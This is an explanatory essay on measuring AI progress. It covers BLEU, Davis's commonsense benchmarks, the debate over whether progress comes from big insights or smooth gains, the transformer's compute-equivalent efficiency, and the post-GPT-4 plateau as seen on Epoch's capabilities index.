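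Suppose the human translator wrote "She closed the shop at noon". A machine that produces "She closed the shop at night" matches five of six words, four of five word pairs, three of four triples and two of three four-word sequences. Its BLEU score is 0.76, although it has the time wrong. Another machine produces a correct translation, "At midday she shut the store", but scores zero because it matches three words and no pairs. Researchers normally calculate BLEU over a long text, which makes such extreme scores less likely, but the score still depends on matching words rather than meaning.

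Constantin found no upward trend in BLEU, a score for machine translation. In the OpenMT translation contest, the best Arabic-to-English score was 0.48 in 2008 and about 0.40 in 2012, while Chinese-to-English went from 0.30 to 0.32. These figures can't establish a decline, because BLEU also depends on the test text and the number of human reference translations. Human raters judged translations from the neural system Google introduced in 2016 to be 60 to 87% better than those from the system it replaced, although its BLEU scores looked unremarkable, at 0.404 from English to French and 0.263 from English to German. Constantin reported both results and warned that BLEU might not match translation quality. The human ratings deserve more weight because they measure something much closer to what users want.

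### What the language charts missed

SAT analogies allow a direct check on Constantin's language trends. UCLA psychologists later gave SAT analogy questions to GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020. According to Popular Science's *GPT-3 is pretty good at taking the SATs*, GPT-3 scored above the average college applicant.

That result alone isn't much of a break, since specialised programs had already reached about the average by the time Constantin wrote. But GPT-3 wasn't built specifically to solve analogies, and it also matched people on problems modelled on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test in which the subject picks the picture that completes a pattern. A chart with a separate line for each test can't show one system learning to take many of them. Constantin knew about this limitation and had looked for trends in how well systems carried abilities from one domain to another,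 but found none to chart.

In UCLA's *GPT-3 can reason about as well as a college student*, the study's first author, Taylor Webb, stresses that the model gave nonsensical answers when asked to solve physical problems with tools, including some that children solve quickly. Davis had this kind of weakness in mind.

### Davis and common sense

Ernie Davis, a professor at New York University, has worked on common sense in machines since the 1980s. In 2015 he and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in Communications of the ACM that progress on it had been "extremely slow". In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Ernie Davis* (2019), he said that nobody knew how to give computers a basic understanding of the world or how to represent the meaning of language and images, and that the field had no good theory of learning. In his view, deep learning wasn't aimed at these problems. He thought solving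 them would take a "major turnaround" followed by decades of work, and he would be surprised to see human-level AI across the board within 50 years.

Unlike many sceptics, Davis named results that would impress him. One was a program that could answer every question in a set he had designed to be easy for people and hard for computers. Another was a program that could read a basic story, or watch a film, and answer questions about it.

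Davis had described the questions four years earlier in *How to Write Science Questions that are Easy for People* (2015), which argues that school exams are poor tests of AI because examiners leave out whatever every child knows. He proposes asking instead about things so obvious or pointless that nobody would have written them down. Can you fold a watermelon? If you tear a page out of one book, what happens to an identical book with a different cover? Is it all right for George to drink milk with a little bleach in it if he doesn't swallow the bleach? Davis was confident that computers would find at most a few of the questions easy. But he said he wouldn't be very surprised if, in ten years, programs could answer those about time, such as whether the horses of a farmer who died 200 years ago are still alive.

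He had more confidence in another test, the Winograd Schema Challenge. *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (Kocijan, Lukasiewicz and colleagues, 2020) describes a Winograd schema as a pair of sentences that differ in one or two words, which change what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" is the trophy, but if "big" becomes "small", "it" is the suitcase. Grammar doesn't determine what "it" refers to, so a reader seems to need to know how objects fit inside each other.

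Systems had begun to do well on this test before Davis gave the interview. In May 2019 Vid Kocijan emailed him to report that a system built on a language model had scored 75%. Davis (2022), in *What has surprised me in computer technology*, recalls jumping out of his seat. By 2022 the best systems scored over 90%, and that year he and his co-authors published *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022). Before Kocijan's email, Davis had been telling everyone that the challenge would remain unsolved until researchers turned to knowledge-based methods, which give a program explicit facts and rules. He admitted in 2022 that he had been "way overconfident".

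The prediction was wrong. Davis and his colleagues had chosen and tuned each schema so that a machine would need common sense to solve it. Either large models had learned some common sense from text, or statistical patterns in text were enough to get the answers right without it. High scores don't distinguish between these explanations, but they do show that success didn't require the return to knowledge-based methods that he had thought necessary.

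### Where his tests stand in 2026

Even fairly small models now do well on multiple-choice tests of common sense, though size still matters a good deal. In *General Decision Models* (2026), which used samples of 200 questions, a model with 27 billion weights scored 91% on CommonsenseQA, a general test, and 83.5% on WinoGrande, a larger collection of Winograd-style problems. The margin of error on the WinoGrande score is about five points either way. A model with 0.8 billion weights scored 48.5% on WinoGrande, no better than chance.

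Language models have also become much better at understanding short texts. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well or better* (2026) revisits a claim that models do worse than people even on simple statements. It reports lower human scores and higher model scores than the original work did. Llama-2-70B, a model from 2023, is accurate near the ceiling when judged by the probabilities it assigns to possible answers. This comes close to Davis's requirement for a basic narrative, though a puzzle statement is much shorter than a story.

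Davis's demand that a system answer *all* of the easy questions is much harder to meet. *The Carwash Test, Part II* describes an informal trial of the sort of question he wanted machines to get right, whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 feet away. The car has to be there, so the answer is to drive. Of 51 runs with various models, 21 failed outright, 11 passed cleanly and the others fell in between. GPT-5.5 and three earlier versions gave the same wrong answer, word for word, when the tester turned off their step-by-step reasoning. One trick question can't show how common such mistakes are, and several of these failures were the same response repeated.

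The film test is the least settled. Davis gave no questions or pass mark for it, and a model might answer from reviews and plot summaries without following what happens on screen. Mitchell describes a similar problem with a system that answered questions about scientific diagrams. It could still do the task after researchers removed the diagrams, apparently because the wording of the questions gave away the answers. A convincing film test would also need to check whether the model could answer without the film, preferably using a film it had never read about.

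### What Davis has said since

Davis kept testing new models, and in 2020 he and Marcus gave GPT-3 157 commonsense prompts made from about 80 distinct examples. *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (Davis and Marcus, 2022) reports 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. In *Mathematics, Word Problems, Common Sense, and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Davis still found no system that could reliably solve word problems combining elementary mathematics with common sense.

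In January 2025 Marcus and Davis, in *AI still lacks "common" sense, 70 years later*, conceded that newer models no longer made GPT-3's specific mistakes, but they had found others. One model's answer seemed to imply that an astronaut on the far side of the moon could see the Earth, and the model also confused the upswing of a pendulum with its downswing. They argue that developers can fix any single example but that new ones keep appearing. This is good evidence that models remain unreliable. But a list of errors doesn't show how often they occur, so it is weak evidence that models aren't improving. Measuring improvement requires running successive models on the same questions, and on the Winograd schemas the errors became much rarer.

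Davis has been more willing to revise his view of what deep learning can do than his view of what it explains. In 2019 he presented the lack of a theory of meaning as an obstacle to building capable systems. In the 2022 essay, however, he allows that the field may reach human-level AI without such a theory or any significant insight into language or human thought.

His scepticism about the near future has proved less accurate in mathematics. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students. Davis and Marcus (2025), in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold*, called this "awfully impressive", but they called a prediction that world-class AI mathematicians would exist within a year "pure fantasy". They pointed out that an AI system had proved only one theorem of even middling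 importance on its own, in 1996.

Ten months later, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes the result as the first historically significant proof by an AI model. Human mathematicians substantially improved on it within weeks, and one proof doesn't make a model a world-class mathematician in every respect. But Davis and Marcus could no longer cite the lack of important proofs as a reason to dismiss the forecast.

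## The transformer and the dispute over large insights and steady gains

In 2017 eight researchers, most of them at Google, published the transformer, the neural network design behind GPT-3 and the leading language models that followed it. The transformer is the best candidate for an advance in language as important as AlexNet was in vision. It has also become a test case in a long argument over whether AI progress comes from a few large insights or from steady, small gains.

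### The dispute

The argument began on a blog that Robin Hanson shared with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes their 2008 debate, in which Hanson expected AI to develop gradually, like the Industrial Revolution, with each invention enabling the next.

Hanson bases his case on other fields. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in September 2019, he says that most research papers receive few citations and that the most cited papers account for a fairly small share of the total. The pattern is the same in every academic field, so he sees no reason to expect AI to depend more on large advances than the others do. The speed and efficiency of the best locomotives since about 1800 also rose fairly smoothly, with the biggest jumps making up a small part of the whole improvement. Hanson thinks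 big ideas usually need many small ones before they work, which spreads their effect over years. He accepts that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, was a large advance, but no larger than others in seventy years of computing.

Citations are a weak proxy here because they measure how many researchers mention a paper, not how much it improved anything. But Hanson also said that examples of single innovations that made a big difference to a system's performance could change his mind.

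Yudkowsky thinks such innovations are common. AlphaGo added little to the techniques already available, yet it broke the trend in Go. A year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency with 95% of its ideas handled 10% as many transactions. He grants that people can always find some quantity that changed smoothly, but they tend to find it afterwards. He included the transformer, with a question mark, in a list of technologies that had depended on a key insight.

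Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, debated Yudkowsky in 2021. He expects a slightly worse version of any very useful system to come first, because many people are trying to build it and have already made the easy improvements. He argued that large jumps happen where few people have invested, as in Go, where programs leapt ahead when a large laboratory took over from individual programmers. He agreed that the transformer had helped significantly, but he didn't think the gain was huge compared with what researchers were getting anyway from larger models.

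Yudkowsky and Christiano both estimated the probability that AI would be capable of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%, while Christiano gave 4% and later 8%. Experimental models reached the gold-medal score in July 2025. This favours Yudkowsky, who had given the outcome at least twice the probability Christiano did. But it is only one event, and it shows how fast AI improved, not how many ideas the improvement took.

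Yudkowsky and Christiano could both be right, since performance can rise smoothly, as Christiano holds, even if a few ideas produced most of the progress, as Yudkowsky holds.

### What the transformer changed

Before 2017 most language models were recurrent networks, usually of a type called LSTM (long short-term memory). An LSTM reads text one token at a time. After each token it updates its memory, a list of numbers of fixed length, and uses the memory to predict the next token. Anything the model needs from the start of a passage has to stay in memory through every later update until it is used. The model also can't process the hundredth token until it has finished the ninety-ninth, which leaves much of a GPU's capacity for parallel work unused.

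A transformer keeps a separate list of numbers for each token and lets every token draw directly on all the earlier ones, through an operation called attention. From each token's list the network computes three more, called the query, the key and the value. It compares the current token's query with the key of each token so far, which gives every one of them a relevance score. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

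weight of a token = exp(its score) ÷ sum of exp(score) over all the tokens

The result is the average of the tokens' values, using these weights. If three tokens have scores of 2, 0 and 0, their weights are 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, so the result consists mostly of the first token's value. During training, the network learns to compute queries and keys that give useful tokens more weight. For example, it can link a verb to its subject even when twenty words separate them. Each layer processes all the tokens in parallel, so GPUs can train on a whole passage at once.

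Attention was already a few years old in 2017. Researchers had added it to recurrent networks for translation, and the new idea that year was to use attention without recurrence.

### Why the charts look smooth

People who doubt that the transformer was a break from earlier progress often cite the Penn Treebank, about a million words of newspaper text that researchers have long used to test how well models predict the next word. Perplexity on this test fell at a roughly steady rate from at least 2014, and continued at about the same rate through late 2017 and 2018, when the first transformers appeared. Progress may have sped up a little afterwards, but the scores don't show it clearly. The forecaster Matthew Barnett estimated that even GPT-3 was only a year or two ahead of the trend.

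Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, objected to charting progress by perplexity. Nobody had known in advance which abilities a given perplexity would bring, Branwen argued, so a straight line in perplexity could hide sudden changes in what models could do.

Another possible explanation is that researchers' incentives smooth out the gains. In *Researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks*, Ryan Greenblatt points out that a paper needs to beat the record, and that researchers have little reason to keep improving their result once it does. His example is batch normalisation in image recognition. Removing it would make later models much worse, yet the paper that introduced it lowered the record top-5 error on ImageNet only from 4.94% to 4.82%.

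This explains how a large advance can appear on a chart as a small step. It explains less about the following years, because other researchers can beat the new record by making improvements that the first team didn't pursue. If the transformer had been enormously better on the Penn Treebank test, the curve should have steepened by about 2019. Greenblatt also acknowledges that ResNet beat the record by a wide margin, so the incentive doesn't always hold.

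### Small improvements added up to little

The chart can't separate better methods from larger models. Gundlach and colleagues tried to do so by training old and new designs under the same conditions and comparing their compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the old method would need to match the new one. Earlier researchers had treated this gain as a single number for each improvement. Gundlach and colleagues treat it as a function of compute, f(C):

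the new method with compute C ÷ f(C) performs as well as the old method with compute C

If f(C) is 3 at every budget, the improvement saves everyone two thirds of their compute. If f(C) grows with C, laboratories with large budgets benefit more than those with small ones.

They began with the small changes engineers have made to the transformer since 2017. In a transformer with 3.6 million weights, they reversed one change at a time and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

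| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalising values before each layer's main operation, not after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW, a newer algorithm for adjusting the weights | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding, a newer way to represent word order | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a newer function inside each layer | 1.17 |
| Newer schedules for the learning rate | less than 1.05 |

The changes had even less effect together than their separate effects would suggest. Undoing four of them at once, which gives roughly the transformer of 2017, made a difference of a factor of 1.33, compared with the 3.55 expected if their effects multiplied. The combined gain of 7.9 from an LSTM to a modern transformer was also smaller than the product of the separate gains. Gundlach and colleagues compare this with putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine would do worse there than in the Model T because the other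 parts don't suit it, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

The size of this effect depends on how it is measured. The figure of 1.33 comes from curves fitted to many training runs, while individual runs give 2.7, much closer to 3.55. Either way, six years of refinements to the transformer saved only a small amount of compute at this scale.

### The transformer's advantage grew with compute

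Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes on the same web text. The transformers had 1.6 million to 29 million weights, and the LSTMs had 1.6 million to 20.5 million. They tuned the learning rate separately for each design, subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9, and fitted a power law to the best results at each level of compute.

| Design | Exponent b | Extra compute needed to halve the reducible loss |
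|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 | about 31,000 times |
| 2017-style transformer | 0.089 | about 2,400 times |
| Modern transformer | 0.093 | about 1,700 times |

The last column follows from the exponents, since halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/b) times as much compute. Diminishing returns on compute are severe for all three designs, but much worse for the LSTM. Switching from the LSTM to the transformer changed the exponent a lot, while the refinements since 2017 barely changed it.

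Because the exponents differ, the gain depends on the compute budget. An LSTM needs about 24 times more compute to match the improvement that a modern transformer gets from 10 times more (10 raised to the power 0.093 ÷ 0.067), so each tenfold increase in the transformer's budget multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. In the experiments, the advantage was 7.9-fold at a loss of 5.3 and 29-fold at a loss of 4.4. Extending the curves to 2017 budgets gives about 77-fold, not far from the 60-fold that Ho and colleagues had attributed to the same switch.

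These figures help explain the Penn Treebank chart. The compute behind notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, so a 77-fold gain equaled roughly three years of that growth. That is a big contribution from one paper, but well short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires for even a moderate discontinuity. Systems trained only on the Penn Treebank's million words used far less compute, and the advantage was smaller at that scale. An eightfold gain equals about a year and a half of growth, which is easy to miss on a chart with a few records a year. These numbers fit well with Christiano's description of the transformer as significant but not huge compared with scaling.

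### The Kaplan and Chinchilla rules

The benefit of better balancing model size and training text also grew with compute. A developer with a fixed amount of compute must choose between a larger model and more training text, because the compute needed is roughly proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the number of tokens. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any increase in compute for a larger model. With ten times more compute, their rule makes the model 5.4 times larger and the training text 1.9 times longer. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the two should grow about equally, by 3.2 times each for the same increase in compute. People call this the Chinchilla rule, after the model the DeepMind team trained to test it.

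Later researchers traced the error in the Kaplan rule to the small size of the experiments, a count that left out some of the models' weights, and a setting at the start of training that stayed fixed when it should have varied. The error wasted little compute at first, but the waste grew with the training budget. By the formula that Gundlach and colleagues derive, a developer following the Kaplan rule used about 1.2 times as much compute as necessary at 10^20 FLOP, 3.7 times as much at the 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10^22, and about 18 times as much at 10^24.

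The saving is hypothetical for many models, since only the companies know which rule they followed. The Chinchilla rule also corrected a measurement rather than introducing a new design, and the correction became valuable because budgets had grown.

### Dividing up the gains

Gundlach and colleagues then estimated that an LSTM would have needed about 3,360 times as much compute to match a transformer trained with the methods and budget of 2023. Because the gains multiply, each gain's share must be calculated on a log scale.

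| Source of the gain | Factor | Logarithm (base 10) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, sized by the Kaplan rule | 352 | 2.55 | 72% |
| Kaplan rule to Chinchilla rule | 3.7 | 0.57 | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6 | 0.41 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 3.53 | 100% |

The first two rows make up the 88% that depends on scale. "Everything else" combines the 1.3-fold gain from refinements with a twofold gain from mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. Gundlach and colleagues took the twofold figure from other people's work.

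Ho and colleagues had estimated a much larger total, about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, by fitting a statistical model to hundreds of published language models. The new total is 6.5 times smaller, though on a log scale it is still about four fifths of the older one. The difference could come from better training data, better ways of splitting text into tokens and many small unmeasured improvements, or from errors in the extrapolation.

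### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The largest transformer in the experiments took roughly 2 × 10^17 FLOP to train, by the usual rule of six operations per weight per token. The 2023 budget was about 65,000 times larger. No one has trained an LSTM with anything like that much compute, so the 352-fold gain comes from extending two fitted lines far beyond the data.

Small errors in the slopes greatly change the total over that distance. If the difference between the LSTM's exponent and the transformer's is 25% smaller or larger than measured, the total falls to 485 or rises to 35,860, even if the curves still match the measured losses at 10^16 FLOP. The statistical error in the exponents is much smaller than 25%. Tuning is a larger worry, because engineers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs. A better-tuned LSTM might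 have a steeper curve. Gundlach and colleagues did try to improve their LSTMs. Removing the dropout that the older recipe recommended lowered a small LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9, but adding a second layer made their LSTMs worse.

Other studies have found mixed results. Gundlach and colleagues report that Droppo and Elibol (2021) also found a steeper curve for transformers in speech modelling. But they also cite Hestness and colleagues (2017) and Bansal and colleagues (2022), who found that changing the design or the training algorithm hardly affected the slope.

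Anson Ho, the lead author of the 22,000-fold estimate, reviewed the research in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. He finds the argument about scale persuasive but calls the extrapolation heroic, and he notes that the slopes might change at larger budgets. He was discussing an earlier version of the study, which put the total at more than 20,000-fold for 10^23 FLOP. The curves in the current version imply roughly 6,500-fold at that budget, a threefold revision that shows how uncertain the total is. The transformer's dominant share is less uncertain, because the two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain across the range of slopes that Gundlach and colleagues tried.

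Ho is just as critical of his own estimate. He assumed that methods improve at a constant rate and that every laboratory has equally good methods at any given time, which he now calls clearly false. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower. So the gap between 3,360 and 22,000 isn't strong evidence against either figure.

### How one insight can look like a steady trend

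If researchers invented nothing after the transformer and only trained larger ones, on budgets that grew 4.1-fold a year, the transformer's advantage over an LSTM would keep growing. Gundlach and colleagues put that growth at about 63% a year. All of it would come from one paper and a growing supply of chips, but someone who measured progress against an LSTM would see a smooth exponential improvement in methods and might conclude that hundreds of researchers were each contributing a little.

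The result also depends on the method chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers. The efficiency of these models relative to an LSTM grows by 63% a year, but they remain twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer throughout, so the growth rate by that comparison is zero. Both calculations are correct, so anyone who claims that methods improve by a certain percentage a year has to state the old method and the compute budget.

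Progress at small, fixed compute budgets was much slower than the headline figures suggest. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10^16 FLOP, better methods may have reduced the compute needed by only a factor of 20 over a decade, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement Moore's law would bring in the same period.

This supports Yudkowsky on where the gains came from and Christiano on the shape of the curve. It supports Hanson's view less, since a single change that accounts for 72% of the measured gain is the kind of example he asked for. He could correctly reply that the transformer needed years of complementary work on chips, software and stable training before anyone could benefit from it, and that FLOP-based measures omit most of that work. But those measures also omit the time the transformer saves by processing tokens in parallel, so they understate the original insight as well.

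### Estimates from 2026

Gundlach and colleagues mostly tested model design and left training data aside. Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han studied both in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text. They trained models using combinations of the two, with up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient.

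The comparison starts with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so it leaves out the largest step, the move to the transformer itself. Within the transformer era, its results match Gundlach and colleagues' finding that design changes saved little compute at small scale. The gains from data look more like Hanson's picture, since they came from engineers collecting more of the web and filtering it better rather than from a single famous discovery.

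Patel and Han conclude from the benchmark scores that data and recipes contributed almost independently. Measured in compute, however, their combined gain was clearly less than the product of their separate gains. From 2019 to 2025 it was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold in total, whereas multiplying the separate gains of 12-fold and 3.7-fold would give 44-fold. Patel and Han also expect filtering to matter less for large models, which can learn from poor text without much harm. They think the main achievement of research on model design was to make very large training runs possible, by keeping them stable and within memory limits, an achievement that a comparison of small models can't measure.

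The published rates differ widely, partly because they describe different things.

| Estimate | What it covers | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | about 3-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Mostly model design, at the budgets of leading models | about 2.1-fold |
| Patel and Han | Data and recipes, at 10^19 FLOP or less | 1.57-fold |
| Epoch AI (Ho's best guess) | All training, including the stages after pretraining | about 10-fold, with a range of 2 to 50 |

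Ho's guess of a tenfold gain each year would mean that methods became a million times more efficient in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose design isn't radically different from GPT-2's. He finds this hard to explain by new algorithms alone and thinks much of it came from better data. Some of that data comes from larger models. DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate the larger BERT, kept 97% of BERT's performance with 3% of the training compute. But that 3% leaves out the compute used to train BERT, so it overstates the gain in efficiency.

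The "everything else" row may also include another large advance, mixture-of-experts models. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two papers in which the benefit of these models grows with compute. One estimates a 7-fold gain at 10^22 FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP, whereas Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant twofold gain. The two estimates differ widely, but either would increase the share of progress that depends on scale.

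Forethought also argues that growing budgets make such insights harder to miss. If nobody had invented the transformer by 2026, even a badly built one might beat an LSTM by a factor of 100 at today's scale, and somebody would notice. On this view, the transformer was a large advance, but its discovery didn't depend on one brilliant team. Small trials can also overstate a change's value. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has described many changes that look good in small models but stop helping in large ones.

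If most gains depend on scale, progress in methods should slow when compute stops growing. Epoch AI has some early evidence against a strong version of this prediction. Models became more capable in the year before Ho's review, even though training compute grew little. Ho thinks better data explains this more easily than the delayed benefits of an old design.

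## The plateau reported after GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and for about a year nobody released a clearly better model. Some critics concluded that the approach was reaching its limits. Others had made a similar argument about image recognition a few years earlier, based on concerns about cost.

### The rising price of accuracy

In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020), Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues examined 1,058 research papers on image recognition, translation and three other tasks. They concluded that progress in all five depended heavily on extra compute and would soon become too expensive to continue in the same way.

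Part of their case was theoretical. To make its errors k times smaller, a statistical model needs at least k² times as many training examples, because random error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. Deep networks tend to have more weights than training examples, so the number of weights must also grow by a factor of k². Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of examples times the number of weights, so it grows by a factor of at least k⁴. Making errors ten times smaller takes at least 10,000 times as much compute.

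In practice, compute grew even faster than that. Thompson and colleagues plotted the error of published ImageNet models against compute on logarithmic axes and fitted a line with a slope of −0.11. Turned around, the line gives:

compute needed = constant × (1 ÷ error)^9

Halving the error takes about 500 (2^9) times as much compute. The 95% interval for the exponent of 9 runs from 7 to 13.9, and differences in compute explained 43% of the variance in performance. A second estimate, based on the chips each team used and how long they ran, gave an exponent of about 14.

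A year later, Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2021) presented the result as a forecast in *Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns*. The best system in their data had an error of 11.5%, apparently counting only its first guess. If recent gains continued, the error would fall to 5% by 2025, but training such a system would cost $100 billion and emit as much carbon dioxide as New York City does in a month. They expected researchers to find more efficient methods or abandon the problem rather than pay this.

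ImageNet systems did not reach 5% error on schedule. Google's CoCa set a record in 2022 with an error rate of 9.0%, and no published system seems to have reached 5% by the end of 2025. CoCa took about five days to train on 2,048 of Google's chips, which would have cost very roughly a million dollars to rent. Nobody spent close to $100 billion on an image classifier, so the cost forecast was never tested directly.

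The forecast also depended heavily on the exponent. This table starts from $1 million, which Thompson and colleagues gave as the approximate cost of the 11.5% system.

| Exponent | Extra compute to go from 11.5% to 5% | Cost with 2020 methods and prices |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 340 times | $340 million |
| 9 | 1,800 times | $1.8 billion |
| 14 | 116,000 times | $116 billion |

The $100 billion figure matches the steepest exponent. It also assumes that methods do not improve, although Thompson and colleagues estimated that three years of better algorithms had the same effect as a tenfold increase in compute. Five years at that rate would cut the cost about 46-fold, to between $7 million and $2.5 billion. Thompson's group doubted that this rate applied to the best systems, and thought that finding better algorithms might take more compute.

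Progress on ImageNet did slow, as feared, but cost is an unconvincing explanation because AI companies were soon spending far more on language models than CoCa's budget. Mislabelled photographs left less and less to gain on ImageNet, and many researchers moved on to other tests.

Language models were becoming expensive too. OpenAI spent more than $4 million on training GPT-3, and when its researchers found a mistake in the setup, they left it in because retraining the model would have cost too much. Developers spent much more on later models, and by 2024 critics were asking whether the extra spending still improved the models much.

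### Marcus's case in April 2024

Gary Marcus made the best-known argument that progress slowed after GPT-4. In *Evidence that LLMs are reaching a point of diminishing returns*, written thirteen months after GPT-4's release, he responded to a chart that OpenAI had published to promote GPT-4 Turbo. The chart left out older models, so he plotted them himself. On MMLU, GPT-3 had scored far above GPT-2, and GPT-4 far above GPT-3, but GPT-4 Turbo scored only slightly above GPT-4.

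He acknowledged the objection that a model scoring 85% has little room to improve, so he turned to Connections, a New York Times puzzle in which players sort words into groups. He estimated that bright people can get more than 90% on it, a score no model came close to. Scores again rose sharply from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 and modestly from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo.

Marcus's best evidence was that five to seven models from different companies had reached GPT-4's level and none was decisively ahead. When several well-funded teams get stuck at the same level, a limit in their shared method becomes more likely, whereas bad management or bad luck could explain a stall at OpenAI alone. The models also still made things up and made silly mistakes, problems he had warned about in 2022.

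He was also right about a common confusion. The writer Ethan Mollick had claimed the capabilities of language models were doubling every 5 to 14 months. The claim was based on research by Ho and colleagues, who estimated how quickly the compute needed for a *fixed* level of performance was falling. That doesn't imply that the best models were getting twice as good, and it's unclear what "twice as good" would mean.

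The crowding could have come from later teams copying a successful design, since they would reach the leader's level one after another whether or not the leader had hit a limit. Thirteen months was also short compared with the almost three years OpenAI took to get from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so a critic could have drawn much the same chart in the summer of 2021.

More evidence for a slowdown came in November 2024, when The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported disappointing results at Google and Anthropic too. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

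### How to put many tests on one scale

Two charts can't settle whether models in general had stopped improving, and MMLU was nearly saturated. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) gets around this by combining tests of very different difficulty, 41 of them in mid-2026. It uses item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. The formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark is:

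expected score = σ(a(θ − b)) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's capability, b is the benchmark's difficulty and a is its slope. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.

Suppose an easy test has a difficulty of 100 and a hard one has a difficulty of 120, both with a slope of 0.1.

| Model | Capability | Score on the easy test | Score on the hard test |
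|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 50% | 12% |
| B | 120 | 88% | 50% |
| C | 140 | 98% | 88% |

Each model is 20 points more capable than the last. On the easy test alone, progress seems to collapse, with the gain falling from 38 points to 10, while on the hard test it is steady. In practice, nobody knows the models' capabilities or the tests' difficulties beforehand, so Epoch AI estimates them together with the slopes by finding the values that best fit the observed scores. Models tested on both connect the two scales. Near the top of a test, the formula behaves almost exactly like log error, so each halving of the errors corresponds to the same gain in capability points.

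The slope matters because some tests cover a much narrower range of ability than others. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems, are about equally difficult on Epoch's scale. But a model needs to gain about 13 points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 points to do the same on WeirdML. Steady progress in capability would therefore look much more sudden on ARC-AGI than on WeirdML.

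Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These numbers are arbitrary, so a model at 160 isn't twice as capable as one at 80. Epoch does treat equal differences as equally impressive, in theory, anywhere on the scale. This assumes that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve, differing only in slope and difficulty. A different curve would stretch some parts of the scale and compress others, though it would rarely change which of two models scored higher. Developers can also tune models for popular benchmarks, which would raise index scores without making the models more useful.

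### One flat year

On this index, Marcus's description of the year after GPT-4 was accurate. The table gives selected scores from Epoch AI's data of September 2026.

| Model | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 |
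| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 |

The best score rose by 0.3 points between March 2023 and February 2024. The 90% intervals for these early models are six to nine points wide, so the real gain may have been a few points, but it was much smaller than later gains. Marcus was also right about the crowding. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 127.2 in May 2024, and DeepSeek-V2, from a Chinese company, scored 124.6.

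The plateau soon ended. Within eight months of the essay, the best score had risen 15 points, about fifty times the gain during the flat year.

Orion, released as GPT-4.5, looks less disappointing in this table than in the press reports. It scored 11 points above GPT-4, a gap nearly as large as the 13 points between the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. But that gain took two years, and OpenAI's o1 was already five points ahead of GPT-4.5 when GPT-4.5 was released.

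### Reasoning models and the new trend

OpenAI's o1 was a reasoning model, a type of model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Developers train such models with reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems with known answers, and an algorithm adjusts its weights to make the steps that led to correct answers more likely. Letting the model write for longer can improve its answers further.

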